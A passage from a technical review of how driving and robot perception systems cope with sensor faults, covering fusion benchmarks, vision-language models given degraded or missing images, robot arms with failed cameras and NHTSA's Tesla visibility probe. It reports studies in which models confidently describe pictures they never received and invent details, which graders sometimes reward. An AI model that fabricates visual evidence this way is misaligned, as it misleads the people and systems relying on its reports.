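| Rotation between camera and lidar | 1°, 2°, 3°, in 20% to 60% of the data | 68.5% to 80.9% |
| Frozen frames | 20%, 40%, 60% | 74.2% to 78.8% |

The two benchmarks give very different results for TransFusion with misaligned sensors. It kept over 99% of its score in the test by Yu and colleagues, with rotations of up to 5°, but only 68.5% in MultiCorrupt, the lowest of the five networks. This is probably because Yu and colleagues changed the calibration of the cameras, on which TransFusion hardly depends. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its low MultiCorrupt score to disturbed lidar data. A single figure for "robustness to misalignment" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which sensor moved.

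### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared their network, MoME, with about ten others. These are some of the mAP scores:

| Network | Healthy | All cameras lost | All lidar lost | 4 of 32 lidar beams | Lidar limited to 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
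| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 68.5 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.5 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

The networks' scores differ by less than three points when all sensors work, but range from 0 to 42.5 without lidar. A buyer who compared only the scores with working sensors would not see how much the networks differ when lidar fails.

Yu and colleagues propose a sensible minimum standard that a fusion network with one failed sensor should do no worse than a network built only for the other sensor. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, a lidar-only network scored 56.2 and a camera-only network 34.9. DeepInteraction falls short of the standard whichever sensor fails, and BEVFusion falls far short when lidar fails. CMT and MoME meet the standard, although the camera-only network is old and newer models would set a higher one.

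Results from 2026 are mixed. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports keeping 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. MoME keeps about 89% and 60%, so neither is better in both cases. Ding and colleagues' network outscored BEVFusion on thinned lidar, by 55.3 to 47.3 with four beams and 22.8 to 11.3 with one. When they degraded both sensors at once, their network led by 63.9 to 58.9 in heavy simulated fog but by only two points in snow.

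### Healthy training data

A common explanation for these failures is that the networks train almost entirely on data from healthy sensors. Yu and colleagues point out that the standard datasets come from specially equipped cars whose builders try to minimise hardware errors. If this were the only cause, training on simulated faults should solve the problem.

Adding examples of sensor faults to the training data of a network called MVX-Net raised its average score with camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1, but lowered its average with lidar faults from 26.4 to 24.6 and its score with healthy sensors from 61.0 to 59.4. The lack of such examples therefore explains part of the weakness, at least for cameras. Design also seems to matter, because the network of Ding and colleagues was trained only on healthy data and still did better than the others in their comparison.

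Training on faults also requires data that include the relevant ones. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) found that public datasets for difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather and rarely include faults in hardware, calibration or sensor software. A network trained on these datasets may therefore get no examples of a failing lidar laser.

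### Reliance on the lidar

There is strong evidence that many networks depend too much on one sensor. Yu and colleagues report that adding cameras to TransFusion improves its detection score by only 1.5 points. Camera faults hardly affect TransFusion because it makes little use of the cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues trace this reliance on lidar to the first step of the design, where TransFusion chooses its candidate objects from the lidar points alone. Without lidar points, it has no reasonable candidates to check against the camera images.

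Thinned lidar data can also do more harm to networks that start from object queries. In *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023), a network that mixed camera and lidar features by convolution lost about 22% of its score with four lidar layers left and 72% with one. A network based on object queries lost 54% and 96% in the same two cases.

Over-reliance on lidar does not fully explain these failures. In one test, Park and colleagues removed the lidar points from each object with a probability of 50%. This roughly halved the score of a lidar-only network, from 56.2 to 28.4. The MIT version of BEVFusion fell only from 68.5 to 63.2, so it must have found many of the affected objects with its cameras. Yet it scored 0.2 when all lidar points were missing. The cameras still supplied the information that had been sufficient for single objects, but the later layers could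 no longer use it because the completely empty lidar grid differed so much from their training inputs.

### No input for sensor health

A standard fusion network has no input that states whether a sensor works. It has to work this out from the images and points themselves, and MoME provides some evidence of how far this is possible. MoME has three decoders, the parts that turn features into objects. One uses both sensors, one uses only lidar and one uses only cameras. A small router network selects a decoder for each query. Park and colleagues counted its choices:

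| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| All lidar lost | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| All cameras lost | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar limited to 120° | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router hardly needs a health input when a sensor fails completely. Its response to the narrowed lidar was also appropriate, since it sent 62% of the queries to the camera decoder when about two thirds of the surroundings had no lidar data. With mud, it sent only 15% to the lidar decoder, and in fog its choices were nearly the same as with healthy sensors. A separate health signal would therefore be most useful for partial faults. None of these benchmarks compares the same network with and without such a signal, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

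In Park and colleagues' results, every fusion network with scores for both conditions did worse with six black pictures than with mud, which still lets some of the view through. Yu and colleagues concluded that networks cope better with a black picture than with a muddy one, but their comparison doesn't really support this, because they tested the loss of one camera at a time against mud that appears to have covered all the cameras.

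### Confidence under unfamiliar conditions

If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A sensor fault causes a distribution shift, meaning that the input no longer resembles the training data, and perhaps only 50 of every 100 such detections are then correct. Engineers can use labelled recordings to rescale the confidence values, but a correction based on recordings from healthy sensors may not suit data from a damaged one.

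*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that also measures how familiar the data are. It stores statistics on how densely the network's internal descriptions of objects are packed on normal data, then checks how far new descriptions deviate from them. It estimated uncertainty better than standard rescaling methods on both normal nuScenes data and MultiCorrupt's damaged data. This suggests that ordinary rescaling can be improved, but it doesn't prove that confidence always stays high after a fault. In the invented example, the pedestrian was missed because the confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.15. Calibration also applies only to detections, so a pedestrian whom the network misses has no confidence value for the planner to check.

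Confidence is also a poor guide to which sensor is working. Park and colleagues ran all three of MoME's decoders and kept the most confident answer. On healthy data this scored only 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder, because the three had learned different confidence scales. When sensors failed, this version scored 113% of its healthy score, the highest ratio of all, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that this was only because the healthy score was so low. A poor network can therefore rank well on any benchmark that compares networks by the share of performance they keep.

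### Drift that stays within normal limits

An anomaly detector compares new data with examples of normal data. Slow drift can pass this check, as it passed the altimeter's innovation test. If engineers regularly update the examples, the new ones may include the drift. If the examples are never updated, the detector needs a wide margin to allow for changes in weather and scenery, and the drift can stay within that margin for a long time.

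Cameras and lidar can drift out of alignment. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) explains that engineers usually measure the position and angle between the two sensors once and treat them as constant, although vibration and temperature changes shift them. The experimenters tried to detect and correct simulated drift. Corrections based on a single frame failed even when the drift was mild. Combining several frames revealed severe rotation, but the experimenters could not find a confidence rule that safely separated good corrections from harmful ones. This is one negative result for one type of fault, but it supports the view that small drift is the harder case.

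### What the planner receives

The planner normally receives a list of objects. If the rear camera fails, it also needs information about which areas the car can no longer observe, so that it can avoid reversing or changing lanes. The robust networks do not provide this information. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor or the type of fault.

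How much this matters for driving is less certain, because the benchmarks above measure only detection. A network might miss many distant parked cars without affecting the route, or miss one nearby cyclist and cause a crash. Possenti and colleagues list tools that inject faults into a complete driving system, including DriveFI, which searches for the faults with the greatest effect on safety. Such tests would be better evidence about the planner than mAP scores.

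### Removing sensors during training

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which means removing all camera or all lidar data from some training examples and still training the network to find the labelled objects. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half the examples, only cameras in a quarter and only lidar in a quarter.

CMT, which was trained with dropout, scored 38.3 without lidar, while several networks without this training scored about zero. It also kept the largest share of its healthy score in MultiCorrupt, averaging 86.5%. But CMT has a different design from the others, so the whole difference can't be due to dropout. Beemelmanns and colleagues say the method seems to help but still needs testing on other designs.

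Dropout, which deletes all of a sensor's data during training, teaches the network to produce better detections without that sensor. This only masks the fault, because the network has no output that reports the loss. Complete data loss is also the easiest failure to simulate, and a real sensor may instead send noise, a partial image or old data.

### Separate decoders for each sensor

MoME combines dropout with its three decoders. Park and colleagues first trained the decoders on complete data. They then kept the decoders fixed and trained the router, deleting the camera data in a third of cases and the lidar data in another third. Because they knew which sensor's data they had deleted, they could label each case with the correct decoder.

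The router examines only the features near each query, which matters for partial faults because a lidar with a blocked left side still works on the right. On average across the faults, MoME kept 80.5% of its healthy mAP with this restriction and 74.1% without it, while the single-decoder design it was based on kept 78.4%. The improvement is fairly modest, but it adds little processing time, with each scene taking 274 milliseconds instead of 270.

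The router's choices could serve as a rough fault report. If the router suddenly sends 92% of queries to the camera decoder, the lidar has probably failed. Park and colleagues do not test the router as an alarm, and it would be of little use in fog.

Ding and colleagues also use three experts, but first split the features from each sensor into a part that both sensors share, such as an object's position and size, and a part that only one provides, such as colour. Training rewards the network for making the shared parts from camera and lidar similar. If fog blurs the camera image and removes distant lidar points, each sensor may still preserve a different portion of the shared information. The network could make the shared features match by setting them all to zero, so the researchers added a temporary detection head that has to find objects with those features alone. Across all their tests,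 the complete method kept an average of 81.7% of healthy performance, up from 77.4%, but it does not report faults either.

*SARFusion* (2026) selects a camera, lidar or combined branch for each query, based on local evidence and an estimate of sensor reliability for the whole scene. It notes that many earlier methods focus on types of damage defined in advance.

### Learned reliability weights

A network can also change how much each source contributes without switching completely. Grace-BEV, the method of Zhang and colleagues, calculates camera features in two ways. Version A uses lidar distances to place them on the grid, and version B uses only the images. It then mixes them:

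camera features = α × A + (1 − α) × B

A small network calculates a weight α between 0 and 1 from the average and maximum of the lidar features. When α is 0.9, the result depends mainly on version A. If the lidar fails and α falls to 0.1, the result depends mainly on version B, which contains no damaged lidar data. Another set of learned weights then adjusts the combined camera and lidar features in each cell.

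Zhang and colleagues added Grace-BEV to three existing networks. Without lidar, the networks' scores rose from 0.0 to as much as 34.7, and with both sensors working they rose by up to 1.4 points. MoME scores higher without lidar, but Grace-BEV is a small addition to existing networks and shows how much useful camera information they had left unused.

Zhang and colleagues warn that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. Training adjusts α to improve detection, so it can take any value that doesn't harm the result. On an empty road, for example, a wrong α may have no effect. The internal code in Rapid Motor Adaptation has the same limitation.

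*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a network that sets weights using an estimate of uncertainty, derived from differences between its internal representations. The network had to assign every lidar point to an object or a type of surface. When sensors failed, its quality fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about five for a strong existing method. When the experimenters rotated the sensors relative to each other, it scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than existing methods.

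Other researchers have developed modules that engineers can add to an existing network. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) handles a missing or damaged camera or lidar, while *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) is designed to repair damaged features before the network combines them. The repair works only if the sensor still sends some usable data.

### Detecting dirt and misalignment

Dedicated networks can detect dirt on a car's camera lenses. *SoilingNet* (2019) introduced one to alert the system when its vision will get worse. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each one is dirty. A planner could use this map to identify the blocked part of the view, and the car can start a lens washer. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes dirt detection as a complement to networks that tolerate dirt. This seems right, because tolerating dirt does not get the lens cleaned.

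*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects misalignment between camera and lidar. The network compares features from both sensors and classifies them as aligned or misaligned, a simpler task than calculating their exact relative position and angle. It was faster and more accurate than existing methods, and its output is enough to trigger a warning or a more thorough calibration.

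However, comparing two sensors can't show which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) avoids this problem by checking the lidar against the car's motion. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and buildings should move straight backwards in the lidar data. If a knock has turned the lidar 1° to the left, they appear to move at a slight angle. The method needs no other sensor and detects errors separately for each axis of rotation. At 100 m, a 1° error shifts a vehicle's apparent position sideways by about 1.75 m, half the width of a typical motorway lane.

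Each detector covers only the faults its designers chose, so a car would need several detectors. Someone would also have to decide how the planner should respond to each warning.

### Simulated damage and real conditions

Almost all the scores above come from simulated faults, though some simulations contain real elements. For example, Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it and pasted the spots onto the driving images. But real mud also changes over time, and a failing sensor may have several problems at once.

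Results can also depend on the dataset. Without its front camera, MVX-Net lost 13.2 points on nuScenes but only 2.6 on Waymo.

Recordings of real bad conditions are hard to interpret too. TransFusion kept 98.8% of its score in MultiCorrupt's simulated darkness, but on real night recordings from nuScenes it scored only 39.8, compared with 66.9 overall. The night recordings must be harder for reasons other than darkness, such as a different mix of objects, because the lidar-only version of TransFusion also scored just 37.5 on them, and lidar doesn't need daylight. The low night score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the simulation is far too mild.

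Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit that should at least make simulated tests broader. It contains 94 kinds of fault (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. It also labels every frame with the type of fault and the affected part, so researchers can test whether a program identifies the fault as well as whether it still detects objects. It reproduces the symptoms that a fault causes in the data, but not the physical breakdown of the sensor.

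A better comparison would record the same scene with a damaged sensor and a healthy one, to show what the damaged one missed. *TiledSoilingNet* mentions an experiment in which researchers dripped water on one camera lens and kept a second one clean. The same setup would work with a scratched lens or an old lidar.

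## Vision-language models given degraded images

A fusion network can report only the types of object its designers chose, so it has no way to report mud on a lens. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, so it could in principle answer a question about the traffic and add that the front camera is dirty. It works in three steps:

1. An image encoder computes features for each part of the camera pictures.
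2. A small network converts those features into the form the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the converted features together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A vision-language model, like a fusion network, still computes features from a black image, so its language model writes an answer. The wording of the question alone makes some answers more likely than others.

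A vision-language-action model outputs movements instead of text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such model, OpenVLA, controls a robot arm. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token that the language model had rarely used for text, so the model writes a movement as seven tokens. If a number runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. Another model, π0, has a separate, smaller network that produces continuous values. With either model, the robot moves, takes new pictures and repeats the process. A driving model can similarly output steering and speed, or a path.

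### DriveBench

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether vision-language models base their answers about driving on the pictures. Their benchmark, DriveBench, uses 200 moments from the nuScenes recordings and 1,261 questions in four tasks:

- **Perception:** which objects matter, and how a particular object is moving.
- **Prediction:** which objects the car should notice next, and what they are doing.
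- **Planning:** what the car could safely do.
- **Behaviour:** how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go.

They tested 12 models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, nine general models with published weights, and two models trained for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins. Each model answered with clean pictures, with 15 kinds of simulated damage (including fog, water on the lens, dead cameras and transmission errors), and with no visual information at all. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, graded the answers from 0 to 100. These are some of the average grades, in the order clean, damaged and no picture:

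| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35, 35, 36 | 51, 50, 49 | 76, 75, 73 | 45, 44, 50 |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 30, 27, 18 | 49, 43, 6 | 61, 63, 53 | 51, 50, 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 24, 20, 14 | 35, 36, 28 | 45, 44, 28 | 48, 39, 12 |
| DriveLM | 17, 16, 9 | 44, 40, 5 | 69, 68, 65 | 43, 40, 28 |

GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when it was given no image. Without images, the prediction scores of Qwen2-VL and DriveLM fell by more than half, but DriveLM kept 95% of its planning score. Degraded images made little difference to most of the models.

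### One question with and without the picture

One perception question asks for the "moving status" of the object at (0.5443, 0.5639) in the rear camera's image, with the options turning left, going ahead and turning right. The coordinates run from 0 to 1 in each direction, so the object is near the middle of the image. An object there is probably a car following on the same road, and most cars on a road are going straight.

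With the clean picture, Qwen2-VL correctly chose "going ahead", but its explanation described the object as a car in the lane ahead, although this camera faces backwards. Without a picture, it chose the same answer, and its explanation described the object as near the centre of the image, with "no visible indicators of turning or stopping".

The grader gave both answers 75 points, including 50 for the right option and 10 out of 15 for awareness of conditions that affect perception, although one answer described a picture that the model did not have. The grader had the question, the correct answer and a short description of the object, but not the picture, so it could not easily recognise an invented explanation. It did sometimes give a lower score when the picture was degraded. For the same question, it gave GPT-4o 100 points with the clean picture and 80 after simulated data errors had destroyed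 the part showing the car.

In one planning example, Qwen2-VL scored higher without the picture than with it, although both of its recommendations were wrong. The correct action was to continue at the same speed. With the picture, the model mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, recommended stopping and received 43 points. Without the picture, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and received 77 points. The invented pedestrian made the second recommendation sound more sensible.

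### Answers that are usually right

An uneven mix of correct answers also made the models look better than they were. Xie and colleagues took their questions from a dataset in which about 79% of the correct answers about the car's own movement were "going straight". They selected a more balanced set for DriveBench, but one model, LLaVA-1.5, still scored exactly 50% on the multiple-choice perception questions by always answering "going ahead".

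GPT-4o scored 59.0% on these questions with clean pictures and 59.5% with none. Both scores are only about nine points better than giving the same answer every time, so degraded pictures could do little to lower them. On the behaviour questions, which had four options, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean pictures, about the same as random guessing, so a stable score on those questions can't be evidence that a model copes well with damaged images.

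People depended on the pictures far more than GPT-4o did. They answered 93% of the perception questions correctly with clean pictures, 67% with something obstructing the lens and 33% in fog. GPT-4o scored 59%, 58% and 61% in the same conditions. The human results are rough because they cover only 15 of the 200 moments, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

### Staying accurate, noticing and declining

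If mud covers half of a car's front camera, a model may still accurately identify a pedestrian in the clear half. Reporting the mud is a separate ability. The model also needs to act on the problem, by saying it can't tell whether the road is clear or by recommending a lower speed. DriveBench's main scores measure only accuracy, and they count lucky guesses as correct.

There is a reasonable case for expecting vision-language models to be good at noticing. Their training data include many photographs taken through wet or dirty glass, so they may recognise conditions that are missing from driving datasets. They can also describe a fault in words that a mechanic could use. Xie and colleagues tested part of this by asking the models to identify the damage from a list, or to count the failed cameras:

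| Damage | GPT-4o | Best model | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and lighting | 57% | 77% | 21% |
| Water or an obstruction on the lens | 29% | 51% | 21% |
| Sensor failure | 44% | 52% | 9% |
| Motion blur and zoom blur | 34% | 80% | 22% |
| Transmission errors | 37% | 45% | 18% |

The best models had some ability to recognise damage, but it was weakest for the problems a car would most need to notice. The models identified weather, which is external to the car, better than dirt on the lens or failed hardware. The two models trained for driving did badly overall, and one of them, Dolphins, identified only 3% of the lens problems. The models also chose from a list of options, which is easier than noticing a fault without being asked. When they were asked about important objects in images that simulated water on the lens, most of their answers included traffic lights and pedestrians that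 were not visible.

A model could recognise damage without using that information. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model identified 80% of the blurred pictures, yet it answered "going ahead" whatever the picture contained. GPT-4o tended to conclude from artificial motion blur that the car was driving fast. That inference is sensible if speed caused the blur, but a camera fault could produce the same picture in a stationary car.

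Xie and colleagues also rewrote the questions to name the damage. Accuracy then fell by about 8 percentage points on average for GPT-4o and 20 for LLaVA-NeXT, which lost 37 points when the prompt mentioned water on the lens. Some replies said that an object's movement could not be determined because the camera had failed. These replies lowered the score because they matched none of the options, although they may be the best replies for a car.

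The same problem could affect the results without pictures. Qwen2-VL's larger version fell from 60% to 23.5% on the multiple-choice perception questions, below the 33% expected from random guessing. It may often have refused to choose, in which case its low score would partly reflect better behaviour than GPT-4o's stable score does.

### Newer models and missing pictures

The DriveBench scores are a poor guide to current models, because newer ones have replaced GPT-4o and the others it tested. Newer models still tend to answer without visual evidence, however. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. The questions covered 20 subjects in medicine, science and everyday vision. On average, the models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the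 time, sometimes inventing details as specific as a car's number plate.

The wording of the prompt affected how often the models described missing pictures. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in benchmarks, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. DriveBench's instructions told the models they had up to six camera pictures and required them to select an option, which may have encouraged invented answers there too.

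Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard visual benchmarks without the pictures, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 did noticeably worse when the prompt said that there was no picture and asked for a guess. Scores in DriveBench fell similarly when the prompt mentioned the damage. None of these questions concerned driving, and the companies have since released newer models, so the results are only indirect evidence about cars built today. They do show that the problem persisted in models released after 2024.

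### Training a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training models to answer when they had the right picture and to decline when the picture was blank or did not match the question. Across ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers to invalid pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer gave any unsupported answers to blank pictures.

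The remaining errors came from mismatched pictures, which were real and of the right kind but not the ones the question was about. In a car, a dead camera resembles the blank picture and a frozen camera resembles the mismatched one, so a frozen camera would be harder to detect if the results carry over to driving. Checking timestamps would be a simpler way to detect a frozen camera than judging the picture.

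Training also made the models decline some questions they could have answered from a valid picture. In a car, an unnecessary refusal might mean braking in traffic, so engineers would have to weigh these refusals against the unsupported answers that the training prevents. They make a similar trade-off when they set the threshold for rejecting an altimeter reading.

### Robot arms with blurred and shifted cameras

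Unsupported answers are harder to hide when a model controls a robot, because the arm either picks up the bowl or misses it. Fei and colleagues tested ten versions of vision-language-action models on simulated tasks. When they replaced every picture with a black one, success fell to nearly zero. They also tested less extreme changes:

| Model | Normal conditions | Blur or fog | Shifted outside camera |
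|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a later version | 97.1% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 16.8% |

The wrist camera explains much of the difference between the last two rows, since the experimenters moved only the external camera. They rotated it by 2° to 10°, which a knock could plausibly do, but they also moved it 15° to 75° around the scene or up to twice as far away, which is far more than a loose mount would cause.

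Later results show that the best models no longer break down under every modest change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a newer model, π0.5, succeeded in 86.7% of the tasks with blur or fog and 84.6% of all the altered tasks. Shifted cameras remain harder. That paper's own model scored 88.1% with blur or fog but only 9.8% with a shifted camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 60.9% with a shifted camera.

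Training on other viewpoints makes models much better at handling shifted cameras. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained only on the normal view succeeded in 16.8% of tasks with shifted cameras. Training on the same scenes redrawn from other viewpoints, with an objective that favours the same action from each view, raised this to 87.2%. Fei and colleagues had already reached 92.8% by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on altered scenes, but their training views differed from the test views by only 5°.

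Training on altered scenes does not carry over to faults that leave the picture unchanged. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version retrained this way. Retraining raised the success rate with a rotated camera from 70% to 87%, but made almost no difference when the fault rotated the direction of the arm's commands.

The same tests showed that OpenVLA-OFT made little use of the arm's reported position. Its success rate stayed at 97% on one set of tasks when those readings were completely false, apparently because it located the arm with its cameras. When the experimenters fed position errors of 2 cm to the controller that moves the arm, success fell from 96% to 47%. A fault in a joint sensor can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on which program uses the reading.

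### Black and frozen cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured what a robot arm does when one of its two cameras fails, as well as whether it finishes the task. These are results for π0.5 in simulation, as percentages of runs, with the fault present from the start:

| Fault | Task completed | Another object moved by over 2 cm | Joint speed above its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
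| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Black outside camera | 23.3% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Frozen outside camera | 2.7% | 39.3% | 85.3% |
| Black wrist camera | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Frozen wrist camera | 0% | 42.7% | 38.0% |

A frozen picture was much more dangerous than a black one. At first the arm moved almost as it would with a working camera, but its movements diverged as the picture became outdated. A likely reason is that a frozen picture never shows the effect of the arm's own movements, so the model keeps correcting an error that may no longer exist. The stuck vane had a similar effect on MCAS.

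On a real arm, π0.5 completed all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the outside camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successful trials with a black image, the arm touched something it should not have, a safety problem that the success rate does not reflect. The simulated arm had come closer to its joint limits with frozen images, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

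Joint readings were a useful backup. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs with joint readings and 28.7% without them. Suh and colleagues also trained models on black images, which raised success in some conditions but increased unintended contact in others.

### Marking a view as missing

In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) use a separate network to repair damaged images before the robot's model receives them. They report near-normal success rates even when the damage is severe. But a repaired image no longer shows that the lens is dirty, and if dirt completely hides an object, the network's reconstruction of that area is a guess.

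*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MINT, a method that gives the model explicit information about camera failures, which standard fusion networks lack. MINT marks a lost camera as unavailable, excludes its features, and trains the model with different cameras missing. For a short time, it can also replace the lost view with a predicted one. If the outside cameras fail, MINT also predicts the wrist camera's view and compares that prediction with the real picture. When the difference grows too large, it stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task.

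In tests on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, cameras were cut off partway through tasks that each model could normally complete. Losing one wrist camera could hurt performance more than losing both outside cameras. MINT improved success for both models tested, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and also ran on a real robot.

In these tests, a robot is supposed to finish the task even if it has lost every camera. The benchmark would count stopping as a failure, just as DriveBench counts "I can't tell" as a wrong answer. A benchmark for robots that work near people would need to give credit for stopping.

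## Detecting poor visibility in Tesla and Zoox vehicles

Stopping when the cameras fail is usually safe for a robot arm but less safe for a car on a motorway. If somebody is at the wheel, the car's software can ask that person to take over. This works only if the software recognises that its cameras no longer show enough of the road, and early enough for the driver to react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's software fails to do this.

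Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary streets, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching its cars from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it made this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The system is meant to detect when glare, fog or airborne dust makes the images unreliable, and then warn the driver. In effect, it estimates the cameras' health, even when the problem is outside the car.

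### Nine crashes

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla submitted the required crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. The timing suggests that the crash report prompted the update, but NHTSA does not claim this.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and another was hurt. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The upgraded case covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, partly because it includes newer models.

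A second document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), opened this stage under the same title as the first. The two documents contain initial findings, an estimate by Tesla and allegations that NHTSA has yet to settle:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA's initial finding |
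| Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes with a late or absent alert, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA's initial finding, with no number of crashes given |
| The updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it | Tesla's own analysis |
| The detector is defective in both its original and its updated form | NHTSA's concern, still under investigation |
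| Six more recent incidents may be related | Not yet analysed |

Missing alerts are linked to missed vehicles. The detector and the driving software use the same cameras, so glare can cause a common-mode failure in which FSD misses the vehicle ahead and the detector fails to report a problem. The car then seems to the driver to be working normally.

By Tesla's own analysis, an update it began developing after the fatal crash would probably have made no difference in six of the nine crashes. Tesla claims only that the update "may have affected" the other three. Nine crashes are too few to measure how much the update improved the detector.

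Investigators also can't tell from the crashes how often the detector fails, because there is no crash report when it works and the driver takes over. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. To calculate a crash rate, investigators would need to know how far people drive with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

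### From pictures to a warning

Tesla has not published a description of its detector. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, the agency names two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asks for their training data and classification thresholds, so they are presumably learned components. A detector of this general type works in four steps:

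1. Engineers collect pictures and label each one as clear or degraded.
2. They train a network to calculate a score from 0 (clear) to 1 (degraded) for each picture.
3. In the car, the software compares the score with a threshold. It may require several high scores in a row.
4. If the score stays above the threshold, the software warns the driver, slows down or hands over control.

The labels can be wrong because a picture of an empty road on a misty morning can look much like one of a road where fog hides a lorry. If the person labelling the second picture can't see the lorry, they may label the road as clear and empty. Engineers could avoid this mistake by also recording the road with radar, or by checking later pictures in which the lorry has become visible.

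NHTSA's letter is a good guide to evaluating such a detector. The agency asks how many pictures Tesla used to train and test each version, and how many of them show fog, glare or dust. It also asks for ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the detector. The counts for each condition matter because a detector trained on many pictures of fog but very few of dust could have a good average score and still miss most dust storms.

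It also calls for four counts: correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases of poor visibility, and clear conditions with no alarm. A single accuracy figure would be misleading. If visibility is poor in only one minute of every 1,000, a detector that never gives an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

NHTSA wants to know how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and then disengage. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the detector can't recognise.

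The letter defines reduced visibility as a loss of visibility that the car can't correct. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights, and it can sometimes deal with a bright light by changing the camera's exposure. This definition suits a health state because the driver needs to know whether the cameras still work well enough, whatever the weather. It also makes labelling harder, because rain that is harmless with new wipers may be serious with worn ones.

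These are all questions, so NHTSA's request for error counts doesn't mean that Tesla lacks them or that the counts are bad.

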